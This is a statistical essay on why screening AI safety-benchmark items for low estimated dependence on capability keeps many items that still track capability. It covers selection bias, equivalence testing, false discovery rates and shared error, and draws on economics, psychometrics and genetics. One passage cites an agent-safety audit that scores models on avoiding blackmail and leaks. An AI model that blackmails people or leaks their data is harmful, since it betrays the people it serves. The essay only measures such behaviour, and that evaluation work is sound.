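Early-season batting averages are a familiar example of regression to the mean, including at the low end. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* lists the averages of 18 major league players after 45 attempts each in 1970 and over the rest of the season, about 370 more attempts each. The eight players with the lowest early averages all improved, from a mean of 0.206 to 0.264, almost exactly the average for all 18 (0.265). Thurman Munson went from 0.178 to 0.316. The six with the highest early averages all declined, from a mean of 0.348 to 0.281.

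The closest measurement on safety benchmarks comes from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who studied items with high estimated discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. To check how stable their estimates were, they randomly divided their models into two halves and fitted an item-response model to each. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items retained only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten random splits.

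Each half had at most 96 models. The researchers chose 25 items from 520 on AdvBench and from 296 on HarmBench, which are the top 5% and top 8%. Items rank that high partly because they separate models well and partly because they happen to suit the particular models in that half.

They then repeated the exercise with priors, assumptions about plausible parameter values that pull in extreme estimates. The top 25 items kept more of their discrimination than before, but still only 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Most of the parameter values hardly changed, so the priors acted mainly on the selected items.

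This result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure selection for low capability loading. The researchers selected items with the highest discrimination on a safety trait, not items with loadings near zero on general capability. Some of the loss also comes from a problem that correlations don't have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that if an item happens to perfectly separate the observed models that pass from those that fail, its fitted discrimination grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better. This is more likely when there are few models. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest estimated loadings would probably fall by less than 72%.

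The informative measure for the builder's screen is the difference between the kept items' true and estimated average loadings. In the illustration, the true average is 0.18 and the average estimate is 0.01, so the difference is 0.17. A percentage would be the wrong measure because it would give a "retention" of about 1,800%. A researcher could get a comparable figure from real data by splitting the models in half, selecting the items with estimated loadings near zero in one half, and reporting those items' average loading in the other.

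### When passing a test for no effect is the selection

Economists have studied a screen much more like the builder's. To estimate the effect of a policy, they often compare how an outcome changed in places that adopted it and in places that didn't. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Researchers commonly check this by testing whether the trends already differed before the policy began, and go ahead if they find no significant difference.

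*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) argues that the datasets that pass a pretest are a selected sample. Roth found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted such a pretest, and could use 12 of them to calibrate simulations. For each of the 12, he simulated two groups on diverging straight-line trends, just steep enough for the pretest to detect the divergence half the time. He then compared the bias in the estimated policy effect across all simulated datasets with the bias across those that passed.

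For the first period after the policy, passing increased the bias in nine of the 12 papers, by as much as 103%. In the other three it reduced the bias, by 29% at most. For the effect averaged over all later periods, the largest increase was 48%.

Estimates for the periods before and after the policy usually share some error. If the treated group was already on a rising trend, a dataset passes the pretest when chance flattens the early part of that trend, and the same error tends to raise the later estimates. The connection is more direct in the builder's screen, because the error that lets an item into the keep band is the same error that appears in the published loading.

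Roth also proves that passing the pretest adds no bias if the trends really are parallel and the pretest treats positive and negative differences alike. This corresponds to the case in which the candidates average zero. His numbers come from simulations with straight-line trends, and he warns that pretests may be unusually weak in published papers, so the numbers don't show how often economists are misled.

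His model of publication helps explain when a screen is worth running. Suppose some studies have diverging trends, and journals publish only studies that pass the pretest. Fewer flawed studies get through, which lowers the average bias in print, but those that do tend to be more biased than usual. Either effect can be larger. The pretest helps least when nearly all studies have the same divergence, so few are sound, or when it can hardly distinguish sound studies from flawed ones.

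In B, studies that are all alike correspond to candidate items whose true loadings differ little (a small t²), and a weak test corresponds to a large estimation error (a large s²). If the true loadings in the illustration had a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.20, B would be only 0.15. An item with an estimate of zero would have an expected true loading of 0.26, only slightly below the 0.30 expected for an item picked at random.

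## How many of the kept items are wrongly counted as flat?

In the running illustration, about 270 of the 2,000 candidate items are flat, meaning their true loadings are between −0.10 and 0.10. The builder keeps about 320 items, but only about 85 of them are flat. The other 235 or so are false flats, items whose estimated loadings fell inside the keep band although their true loadings are outside the margin. The false flat proportion, which is the share of kept items that are false flats, is therefore about 74%.

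These counts follow from the spread of true loadings around each estimate. Items with an estimated loading of zero have true loadings that average 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about 27% of them have true loadings between −0.10 and 0.10. That share is 34% at the lower edge of the keep band and 20% at the upper edge, and averages 26% over the kept items.

| Illustration, 20 models | Flat | Not flat | Total |
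|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 85 | 235 | 320 |
| Dropped | 185 | 1,495 | 1,680 |
| Total | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |

The screen also discards about 185 of the 270 flat items, or nearly 70%. It still does better than chance, because 320 items picked at random would include only about 43 flat ones. About 225 of the false flats have true loadings above 0.10, and about ten have true loadings below −0.10. About 70 of the kept items have true loadings above 0.30, so they depend on capability more than the average candidate item does.

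A larger pool reduces both kinds of mistake, but slowly.

| Models | Items kept | Flat items among them | False flat proportion | Share of flat items discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290 | 55 | 81% | 79% |
| 20 | 320 | 85 | 74% | 69% |
| 50 | 310 | 130 | 59% | 53% |
| 100 | 300 | 165 | 45% | 40% |
| 200 | 290 | 195 | 32% | 29% |

The proportion of false flats also depends on the margin and on the candidates' loadings. If the margin were 0.20 instead of 0.10, about 54% of the items kept with 20 models would be truly flat, instead of 26%. If the candidates' loadings averaged zero instead of 0.30, about 52% of the kept items would still be false flats at the 0.10 margin.

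### The ordinary false discovery rate counts a different mistake

Statisticians who run thousands of tests at once usually worry about claiming effects that don't exist. Each test has a null hypothesis, typically that there is no effect, and rejecting it counts as a discovery. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of a biologist who tests thousands of genes for a difference between two cell populations and follows up a short list. If the tests reject R null hypotheses, V of which are true, the false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to zero when R is zero.

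Suppose a builder applied this to loadings by testing each item for a correlation with capability and dropping the items with a significant one. The discoveries would be the dropped items, so the false discovery rate would describe those items rather than the kept ones. In the illustration, the rate would be zero because the true loadings follow a continuous distribution and no item has a loading of exactly zero. The builder could truthfully report a false discovery rate of zero even though most of the kept items were false flats.

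### Why a non-significant correlation is no evidence of a zero one

A correlation is significant at the 5% level if one at least as large in size would occur less than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. With 20 models, it has to exceed about 0.44 in size to be significant. An item with a true loading of 0.30 falls below that threshold about three times in four.

Goertzen and Cribbie (2010), in *Detecting a lack of association*, give two objections to treating non-significance as proof that two variables are unrelated. One is that a test may miss a real association because the sample is too small. In their simulations with a true correlation of 0.2, 71.4% of the sample correlations were not significant with 50 cases, and about half were not with 100 cases. The other is that a researcher who hopes to find no association benefits from collecting less data, because a larger sample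 makes a non-significant result less likely. With only three cases, the researcher would almost always get a non-significant result.

The illustration shows the same perverse incentive. A builder who kept every item without a significant correlation would keep about 1,700 of the 2,000 items with ten models, about 1,400 with 20 and about 400 with 200. Only about 18% of the 1,400 items kept with 20 models would be flat, which is worse than with the keep band. The keep band is at least defined by the size of the loading, whereas a significance test of zero correlation has no margin.

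### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the loading lies outside the margin. The builder calls an item flat only if the data reject that assumption. In their work on equivalence tests of correlation and regression, Counsell and Cribbie suggest using such a test to show that one psychological scale does not correlate with another, which is close to what the builder wants to show about an item and a capability score.

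The most common version consists of two one-sided tests. Write r for the estimated loading, d for the margin, M for the number of models and z(·) for Fisher's transformation. At the 5% level, the builder declares the item flat if both of these conditions hold:

[z(r) − z(d)] × √(M − 3) ≤ −1.645

[z(r) + z(d)] × √(M − 3) ≥ 1.645

The first condition rules out a loading at or above d, and the second rules out a loading at or below −d. An item whose true loading is exactly d or −d passes at most 5% of the time.

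An estimate of zero is the best case for both conditions. Since z(0) is 0, both reduce to z(d) × √(M − 3) ≥ 1.645, and the smallest pool in which any item can pass is

M = 3 + [1.645 / z(d)]²

For a margin of 0.10, this gives 272 models after rounding up. With that many models, an item is very unlikely to pass, because its estimated loading has to be almost exactly zero. The next table therefore also shows how many models are needed for an item with a true loading of zero to have an 80% chance of passing.

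| Margin | Models needed for an estimate of zero to pass | Models needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 272 | 854 |
| 0.20 | 69 | 212 |
| 0.30 | 32 | 93 |

With the 20 models in the illustration, an estimate of exactly zero supports only the claim that the true loading is smaller than 0.38. The item-level studies from 2026 had between 53 and 192 models. Even if every model counted as an independent draw, an estimate of zero would support only the claim that the true loading is smaller than 0.23 with 53 models, or smaller than 0.12 with 192.

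The simulations by Goertzen and Cribbie are consistent with this arithmetic. With a margin of 0.10 and a true correlation of zero, the test based on Fisher's z never passed with 100 cases, but it passed 43% of the time with 500 and 87% with 1,000. When the true correlation was 0.05, still inside the margin, it passed only 48% of the time with 1,000 cases. They conclude that psychologists may not be able to collect the required samples, but still reject the ordinary test as a substitute.

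Replacing the two one-sided tests with a sharper test does not solve the problem. The sharper test declares an item flat if its estimate is closer to zero than a cutoff, which is chosen so that an item on the margin passes exactly 5% of the time. An estimate of exactly zero always passes, however few models there are. With 20 models and a margin of 0.10, the cutoff is about 0.017, and a perfectly flat item would pass only 5.4% of the time. In the illustration, about 53 of the 2,000 items would pass, and about 39 of those would be false flats. Each item outside the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the items that pass. A 5% error rate per item therefore doesn't imply a false flat proportion of 5%.

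### Correcting for thousands of tests

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to limit the share of false claims in a long list. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true. The builder sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and, as *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) sets out, compares the j-th smallest with

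δ × j / k

where δ is the tolerated false discovery rate. The builder finds the largest j at which the p-value is no greater than this threshold and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

The procedure addresses the builder's problem when combined with equivalence tests, because a rejection then counts an item as flat and the false discovery rate becomes the expected false flat proportion. But the p-value for two one-sided tests is the larger of the two, and with 20 models and a margin of 0.10 it can't fall below 0.34. The procedure's thresholds never exceed δ, so at δ = 0.05 the builder keeps nothing. The same happens with 200 models, where the smallest possible p-value is 0.08.

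Passing an individual equivalence test is not enough for an item to be accepted either. With 500 models, about 70 of the 2,000 items in the illustration would pass at the 5% level, but the procedure would be expected to accept none of them. The lowest possible p-value with 500 models is about 0.013, which meets the procedure's threshold only if at least 506 items have p-values that low, and only 270 items are flat. With 1,000 models, the expected number of accepted items is still zero. With 1,500 models, the procedure accepts about 60 items, nearly all of them flat, and misses the other 210 or so flat items.

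The procedure is so strict partly because an equivalence test computes its p-value as if every item outside the margin sat on the edge, where it is hardest to tell from a flat one. Most items in the illustration lie much further out. Ignoring this is safe, but the builder loses most of the flat items as a result.

A builder could instead run ordinary tests for a nonzero loading, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and keep the items whose loadings aren't significant. With 20 models this would keep about 1,750 items, of which 15% would be flat, compared with 14% of all the candidates. The correction makes it harder to call an item dependent on capability, so the builder would keep more dependent items.

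The builder's tests are dependent because the same models answered every item. According to *A comparison of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with some Bayesian rules* (2008), Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure keeps the rate at the desired level when the test statistics are independent. *Strong approximations of level exceedences related to multiple hypothesis testing* (2010) credits Benjamini and Yekutieli with conditions under which the procedure stays conservative for dependent tests. Their variant for general dependence divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is about 8 for 2,000 tests, so it would require an even larger pool.

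### The chance that a particular item is flat

A false flat proportion of 74% describes the kept items as a group. The statistician Bradley Efron developed the local false discovery rate to describe a single case. It is the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the exact result observed:

local rate at x = π₀ × f₀(x) / f(x)

Here x is the estimate, π₀ is the share of candidates that are null, f₀ is the distribution of estimates for the null candidates, and f is the distribution for all candidates. For the builder, the null candidates are the items that are not flat.

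In the illustration, an estimate of exactly zero from 20 models is about 2.4 times as likely for a flat item as for a non-flat one. But there are about 6.4 times as many non-flat items, so the odds that an item with this estimate is flat are 2.4 to 6.4. That is a probability of 27%, and a local rate of 73%. The probability rises to 63% with 100 models and to about 82% with 200.

With 20 models, narrowing the keep band hardly helps. An item with an estimate of exactly zero has a 27% chance of being flat, compared with 26% for items across the whole band. Keeping only the 50 items with estimates closest to zero would shorten the benchmark but leave almost the same proportion of false flats. With 200 models, narrowing the band helps, because the chance that an item is flat is 82% at zero but only 68% across the band.

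With 20 models, an item is most likely to be flat when its estimated loading is about −0.44, where the expected true loading is zero. Even there, the chance that it is flat is only 48%, so no estimated loading makes an item more likely than not to be flat.

The local rate can be useful even when no item passes an equivalence test, but it requires more assumptions. An equivalence test uses only the item's own estimate and the size of the pool. The local rate also uses the distribution of true loadings, which is known in the illustration but has to be estimated from the same 20 models in practice. If the candidates' true loadings averaged zero instead of 0.30, an item with an estimate of zero would have a 48% chance of being flat instead of 27%.

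### The HarmBench audit guarded against flagging good items

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, the audit of HarmBench with 81 models, included a screen similar to the builder's, but with a cutoff suited to a different purpose. It looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of passing an item. The groups were 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The audit sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band.

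With 398 items, some differences between developers would look large by chance. Stewart, Botter and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 response matrices from their fitted model with no group differences, took the largest statistic in each, and set the cutoff at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceeded. If no item differed between developers, the chance of flagging any would be 5%. They flagged 13 items, and 17 with a second method. When they matched models on separate scores for direct requests, requests with added context, and copyright requests, the two methods flagged one and two items.

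This is family-wise error control, which limits the probability of making any false claim. It makes good items unlikely to be flagged, which suits an audit meant to name specific faulty items. It gives little information about the 385 unflagged items, because with 21 and 11 models, a moderate difference between developers could easily stay below such a high cutoff. The researchers warn that their findings are not evidence that real differences between developers are absent.

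If a benchmark builder applied a family-wise cutoff at the 5% level to the capability loadings of 2,000 independent items, estimated from 20 models, the cutoff would correspond to an estimated loading of about 0.77. The builder would drop about 1% of the candidates and could claim that hardly any of the dropped items were truly flat, but 86% of the kept items would be wrongly counted as flat.

### Anchor items in educational tests

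Psychometricians face the same problem as the benchmark builder when they choose anchor items. To compare two groups of test-takers on one scale, they need items that work the same way in both groups. They seldom know which items do, so they often test every item for group bias and keep those with the smallest bias statistics, just as the builder keeps the items with the smallest estimated loadings. An anchor that includes a biased item is contaminated, and it can make fair items look biased.

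Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015) compared ways of choosing anchors in *Anchor selection strategies for DIF analysis*. They report that in earlier simulations by Wang, Shih and Sun, with 250 test-takers per group, two common strategies found an anchor free of biased items in only 13% and 17% of runs under the hardest conditions. In their own simulations of 40-item tests, all the strategies worked reasonably well when some biased items favoured one group and some the other. When 40% of the items were biased, all in favour of the same group, the older strategies produced many false alarms. For the benchmark builder, this corresponds to candidates whose loadings average well above zero.

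A companion study, *A Framework for Anchor Methods* (2015), distinguishes the risk of contamination, which is how often an anchor contains at least one biased item, from its degree, which is the share of biased items in a contaminated anchor. With one strategy, the risk fell rapidly as samples grew, but the degree was very high and the strategy performed badly. Another strategy produced longer anchors that contained a biased item more often, but a smaller share of their items were biased, and the final results were better. A benchmark of 320 items will almost certainly contain some items wrongly counted as flat, so their proportion is more useful to the builder than the chance of having at least one.

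The companion study also examined simulated anchors that happened to contain no biased items. If these items had been drawn at random, the difference between the groups' scales would have varied around zero. But the unbiased items that the strategies selected shifted the scales systematically in one direction, because the strategies had picked items with large chance errors instead of those with the smallest. This probably happened because the biased items had already displaced the common scale, so an unbiased item looked unbiased only if its own error offset the displacement. Selecting items for a small statistic, as the builder's screen does, can therefore distort a set of items even when every item in it is sound.

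Contamination varies with the selection strategy. In the simulations of *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items*, it was lowest in most conditions when the researchers took the 20% of items that looked least biased, at 0.68% overall. It was highest in most conditions for an iterative procedure that usually selected about seven items. For each strategy, contamination typically fell as the samples grew and as the biased items became more biased. However, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) notes that short anchors may provide too little information to link the two groups' scales.

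Taking only the best-looking items works in these simulations but not in the illustration with 20 models. The simulations use much larger samples, at least 200 test-takers, so a small bias statistic is real evidence that an item is unbiased. Many of the strategies also assume that most items are unbiased, whereas only 14% of the candidates in the illustration are flat. With more models and a mostly flat candidate set, the builder would be in a similar position to the test developers.

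*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) shows how favourable these conditions can be. It tests a method for choosing AI safety prompts that work the same way in different languages, using simulated data in which the biased prompts are known. The method picked 40 anchor prompts. Even when half of all the prompts were biased, no more than 4.2% of the selected ones were, provided that the biases ran equally in both directions. Each biased prompt differed from an unbiased one by the same fixed amount, so none lay just outside the boundary. In the illustration, about 680 of the 2,000 candidates do, with true loadings between 0.10 and 0.30.

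## How does the error show up in the benchmark's total score?

Users of a safety benchmark usually see one number per model, an average over all the items. In the running illustration, about 235 of the 320 kept items are false flats, most of which depend only modestly on capability. This weak dependence is more prominent in the average than in the individual items, because averaging cancels whatever varies independently from item to item and preserves what the items have in common.

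### Small loadings add up

Suppose the builder rescales each item's pass rates to mean 0 and variance 1 and adds up n items to get a total score. Write L for the items' average loading and c for the average correlation between two different items. The covariance between the total and the rescaled capability score is the sum of the n loadings, or nL. The variance of the total is n variances of 1 plus n(n − 1) covariances that average c. The total score's correlation with capability is therefore

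nL / √[n + n(n − 1)c] = L / √[1/n + (1 − 1/n)c]

*Distributed Correlation-Based Feature Selection in Spark* (2019) uses the left-hand form to measure how well a set of features predicts a category. In feature selection, a high value is good, and the value is higher when each feature correlates with the category but little with the other features. The benchmark builder wants a low value, but for a given average loading, a varied set of items tracks capability more closely than a repetitive one.

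The illustration uses n = 320 and assumes c = 0.10, which makes the denominator 0.32. On the 20 models used for selection, the estimated loadings average 0.01, so the total score correlates with capability at about 0.03. Over the whole population of models, the average loading is higher, at 0.18, because the screen favoured items with low estimates. The total score therefore correlates with capability at about 0.56 in the population.

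A builder who checks the finished benchmark on the original 20 models will find that the total score's correlation with capability is 0.03. The check adds no fresh evidence, because this correlation is the rescaled sum of the 320 estimated loadings, and the screen kept only items whose estimated loadings were small.

The correlation of 0.56 is well above the 40% below which Ren and colleagues treated a correlation as low. They used rank correlations, but that would lower the 0.56 only to 0.54 if the scores were normally distributed. The 0.56 is close to the 62.1% they found for LMSYS Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two models' answers. They concluded that benchmarks of this type are highly liable to safetywashing.

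Making the benchmark longer increases its total score's correlation with capability. With the same average loading of 0.18, the correlation is 0.18 for one item, 0.41 for ten, 0.51 for 40 and 0.56 for 320, approaching a limit of L/√c, or 0.57. Short benchmarks correlate less with capability only because their totals contain more item-specific variation.

Even a set of truly flat items can fail this test. With c at 0.10, if all 320 items had a true loading of exactly 0.10, which still counts as flat, their total would correlate with capability at 0.31. To keep that correlation below 0.10, the average loading must be below about 0.03. Individual loadings can be larger than that if the positive and negative ones cancel out.

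Most benchmarks average the raw pass rates without rescaling them, so items on which models differ a lot have more influence on the total. The formula still holds if each item's loading and correlations are weighted by the spread of its pass rates. Items that nearly every model passes have little influence on the total, whatever their loadings.

### How much depends on the correlation between items

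The value of 0.10 for c is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The next table changes only c and keeps the 320 items and their average loadings fixed.

| Average correlation between items | Total score and capability, selection models | Total score and capability, population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

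The selection models give a reassuring figure in every row, but the population figure ranges from a weak correlation to a strong one. The population figure can't rise without limit as c falls, because items that all depend on capability correlate with one another. Items with an average loading of 0.18 have an average correlation of about 0.18², or 0.03, even if they share nothing else. At that value the total score would be almost purely a measure of capability.

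When c is 0.10, capability accounts for about 0.03 and other shared traits for about 0.07. All 2,000 candidates have an average loading of 0.30. If the other traits are equally common among them, their c would be about 0.16 and their total score would correlate with capability at 0.75. In that case, the screen lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.56, though it appears to have fallen nearly to zero when estimated with the selection models.

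Published work gives only indirect evidence about realistic values of c. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one overall ability per model on each of eight safety benchmarks. The abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. The average over all pairs of benchmarks was only 0.10, partly because OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, correlated negatively with the refusal benchmarks. These correlations are between whole benchmarks, and single items correlate less. Still, they suggest that c would be higher in a benchmark of only refusal items and could be very low in one that mixes refusal and over-refusal items, which would make the mixed benchmark more exposed to leftover capability loadings.

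Response noise widens the gap between the items' estimated loadings and the total score's correlation with capability. With one response per model, an item's estimated loading in the earlier example shrank to 0.4 of its true value. The correlation between two such items shrinks to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of its true value. In the formula for long benchmarks, L/√c, both L and √c therefore shrink to 0.4 of their true values, and the ratio is unchanged. The builder with single responses kept about 550 items whose true loadings averaged 0.27. If the items' other shared traits are as strong as above, their total score would correlate with capability at about 0.7, because the noise that hid the items' dependence on capability largely averages out of the total.

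### Errors that many items share

The calculations so far treat each item's error as independent, but the same 20 models answered every item, so a peculiarity of those models affects the errors of many items at once. No published work appears to derive this effect for benchmark items, so the derivation below is new and untested on real benchmark data.

Suppose a model's rescaled pass rate on an item depends on its capability score C, a separate safety trait S (such as a general readiness to refuse), and noise specific to that item.

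pass rate = (true loading × C) + (safety loading × S) + item noise

The safety loading is the correlation between the item's pass rate and the safety trait. Assume that C and S are unrelated over the population of models. In any pool of 20 they will still correlate somewhat by chance. Write g for that chance correlation. Correlating both sides of the equation with C within the pool gives, approximately,

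estimated loading = true loading + (g × safety loading) + the item's own error

The approximation ignores small changes in the spread of the pass rates, which hardly matter for estimates near zero. The middle term is the shared error. g is a single number for the whole pool, although each item has its own safety loading.

When the true correlation between capability and safety is zero, the sample correlation g has a standard deviation of 1/√(M − 1) for M models, which is 0.23 for 20 models. About one pool in five has a g with an absolute value of at least 0.3. If g is −0.3, the more capable models in the pool happen to be a little less safe, and an item with a safety loading of 0.6 has its estimated capability loading lowered by 0.18. If the item's true capability loading is 0.18, its expected estimate is zero, so it appears unrelated to capability.

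For an item like this one, the shared part accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the error variance. The rest differs from item to item and tends to cancel when the builder averages many estimates, but the shared part remains. Suppose the 2,000 candidates have an average safety loading of 0.25. Their average estimated loading then varies from pool to pool with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.23, or about 0.06, compared with about 0.005 if the errors were independent. Writing another 20,000 items would leave the 0.06 unchanged. Only adding models reduces it, and slowly, to about 0.025 with 100 models. Large values of g are more likely when the models in the pool are closely related.

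In the agent-safety audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 in one group of models and +0.07 in another. For an item with a loading of 0.6 on avoiding blackmail and leaks, these correlations would have lowered the estimated capability loading by 0.26 in the first group and raised it by 0.04 in the second.

Safety also comprises several traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) to explain 77% of the variance between models' abilities. Each factor would have its own chance correlation with capability, which would shift the estimated capability loadings of the items that depend on it. OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench load on refusal strictness in opposite directions, so a chance correlation that raises the estimates for refusal items lowers those for over-refusal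 items. The two shifts may cancel in the average over a mixed set, but some items in each group still leave the keep band.

### Which items the shared error keeps and drops

Suppose half of the 2,000 candidate items in the illustration have a safety loading of 0.5 and the other half have a loading of zero, regardless of their capability loadings. The table compares three possible pools of 20 models. Its last three columns give values for the population, not for the pool.

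| Chance correlation in the pool | Safety items kept | Other items kept | False flats | Average true loading | Total score and capability | Total score and safety trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 235 | 160 | 79% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 72% | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| +0.3 | 85 | 160 | 68% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

When the chance correlation g is negative, the safety items' estimated capability loadings fall, and items that depend heavily on capability drop into the keep band. An item with a true capability loading of 0.30 and a safety loading of 0.6 would pass the screen in roughly one pool in nine if g were zero and about one in three if g were −0.3. The kept items' true capability loadings average 0.21, compared with 0.17 in the pool where g is zero.

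With a positive chance correlation, the safety items' estimates rise and the builder discards nearly half of those that would otherwise have stayed. The strongest go first, because the shift is proportional to the safety loading. A perfectly flat item with a safety loading of 0.6 has about a 40% chance of being kept when g is zero and a 27% chance when g is 0.3. (For perfectly flat items a g of −0.3 is just as harmful, because it pushes them out through the lower edge of the band.)

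The version in the bottom row of the table has the lowest average loading and the fewest false flats, yet its total score correlates with capability more strongly than either of the others. Losing safety items lowers c, and the formula divides by √c. With less of the safety trait in the total, capability makes up a larger share of it. Even a builder who knew the true loadings would prefer the wrong version if they judged the benchmark by its average loading.

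In all three cases the kept items' estimated loadings average about 0.01, so the builder couldn't tell from the published loadings which case applied. The builder could measure the safety trait separately and compute its correlation with capability in the pool, but a correlation of −0.3 from 20 models has a 95% interval from −0.66 to 0.16. It could be due to chance or to a real tendency of capable models to be less safe.

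If the relation between safety and capability is real, it is part of an item's true capability loading. An item that measures safety would then depend on capability through safety itself, and a screen that keeps only items with low estimated loading would remove it no matter how many models the builder tested.

### Shared error in gene studies

Geneticists have dealt with shared error for decades, because they often compare thousands of genes across a few dozen tissue samples. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) models the estimated effect of a variable on each gene as the sum of the gene's direct effect, its loading on each hidden factor times that factor's association with the variable, and noise. The association has a real part and a chance part. In a safety benchmark, the variable is capability, the items take the place of genes, and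 the hidden factor is the safety trait, so the chance part is g.

One of their datasets has 31 samples and 22,283 genes, and the variable is gender. Few genes should differ between men and women, so the test statistics should centre near zero. They averaged −1.8, but −0.13 after the researchers estimated and removed 11 hidden factors. Their test for confounding indicates that the association between the hidden factors and gender is real rather than due to chance. The dataset is therefore an example of how one factor can move thousands of estimates together, but it doesn't show how often chance does this.

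In another dataset, with 84 samples, most unadjusted effects were very small. Genes that differ by gender should mostly be related to the X or Y chromosome, but only 11 of the 100 most significant genes were on either. After adjustment for 25 factors, 27 were, so genes with real differences had been hidden among the small effects. Like the builder's screen, one method for estimating the hidden factors infers from a small correlation that there is no real effect. It uses the genes with the smallest correlation with the variable, and the researchers write that it "can easily fail" because that inference is not valid.

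Their own corrections require either a set of genes known in advance to have no effect or an assumption that at least half of all effects are zero. The builder has no such set, because the purpose of the screen is to identify the flat candidates, and can't make the assumption, because most of the candidates in the illustration aren't flat.

The pattern of correlation among the errors matters more than the strength of the strongest correlations. In *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, Sun and Stephens (2018) repeatedly compared the expression of 10,000 genes in two random groups of five human liver samples. There were no real differences between the groups, so the 10,000 test statistics should have formed a standard bell curve. In the individual comparisons they display, the curve was too wide, too narrow or lopsided. Weak correlation is enough to cause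 this if it is pervasive, as happens when a few factors influence every gene. But if the genes formed 5,000 independent pairs, with the two genes in each pair perfectly correlated, the curve would look normal.

By the same reasoning, a benchmark that contains every prompt in two wordings would have little shared error, though it would hold only half as much information as its length suggests. Shared error is much larger in a benchmark where hundreds of prompts depend on the same readiness to refuse. According to a result that Sun and Stephens take from the statistician Armin Schwartzman, the variance of the shift in the curve's centre, measured in squared standard errors, equals the average correlation between the errors. In the illustration that average is 0.25², so the shift has a standard deviation of a quarter of a standard error, which is the 0.06 derived above.

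Refusal items mostly correlate positively, so their estimates are likely to shift together in one direction. Genes can behave differently. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) reports that correlations between pairs of genes in a breast cancer dataset averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.153. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) explains that correlations averaging zero don't move the centre of the distribution of estimates but can still make it substantially wider or narrower.

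Shared error mainly changes how much the outcome varies from pool to pool. In the simulations of *Average Power and λ-power in Multiple Testing Scenarios* (2018), correlating tests in blocks barely changed the average false discovery rate, but it changed how the share of false discoveries varied from study to study. Likewise, the false flat proportion in the illustration stays near 74% on average but is 68% in one pool and 79% in another. The difference in the 2018 simulations vanished beyond about 20,000 tests. It wouldn't vanish for a trait that half of all items share, because adding items also adds more items with that trait.

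### Tests built to shrink a group difference

A similar argument took place in educational testing in the 1980s over the Golden Rule procedures, named after a legal settlement. *Conceptualizations of Test Bias and Adverse Impact* (Tesh, 1990) describes them as requiring test makers to select items on which groups of examinees differ by less than a set amount. The group difference corresponds to the capability loading, and the set amount to the keep band.

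Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987) tested such selection experimentally in *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*. They built test forms that minimised or maximised the difference in average scores, then gave them to random samples of examinees alongside conventional forms. The score differences shifted as intended among the new examinees, while the content specifications and average difficulty stayed the same. This is better than the illustration would predict, perhaps because testing companies usually have far more examinees than a benchmark builder has models. But the sections' reliability and their relationship to other parts of the test changed, which means that selecting on the group difference had altered what the items measured.

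*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987), one of two less favourable studies, applied the procedures to items from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college admissions test. It found that the procedures were ineffective at detecting biased items and could harm reliability and validity.

In *Eliminating Differentially Difficult Items as an Approach to Test Bias*, Flaugher and Schrader (1978) removed 12 questionable items from an 85-item verbal test. The difference in scores between Black and White examinees hardly changed. Reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.89 for White examinees and from 0.87 to 0.82 for Black examinees. The standard formula for the effect of test length predicts a fall to only about 0.85 for Black examinees, so the discarded items had probably measured them better than the average item did.

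## What do held-out models reveal?

Suppose the builder in the running illustration screens the 2,000 candidate items with 20 models and then obtains results from 20 held-out models, which played no part in choosing the items. The 320 kept items' loadings would average about 0.18 on the held-out models, compared with the 0.01 estimated during the screening. If the kept items correlate with one another at 0.10 on average, as assumed before, the total score would correlate with capability at about 0.56 instead of 0.03. The loadings estimated on the held-out models also contain errors, but those errors didn't affect which items the builder kept, so they don't pull the average down.

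Testing on held-out models shows how much the finished benchmark depends on capability, but little about which items are responsible. With 20 held-out models, a single item's loading has a standard error of about 0.24, which is too large to separate false flats from flat items. The average loading over all 320 items varies by only about 0.06 from one set of 20 models to another, if the items share as much error as in the earlier example.

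### Judging a selection by the data behind it

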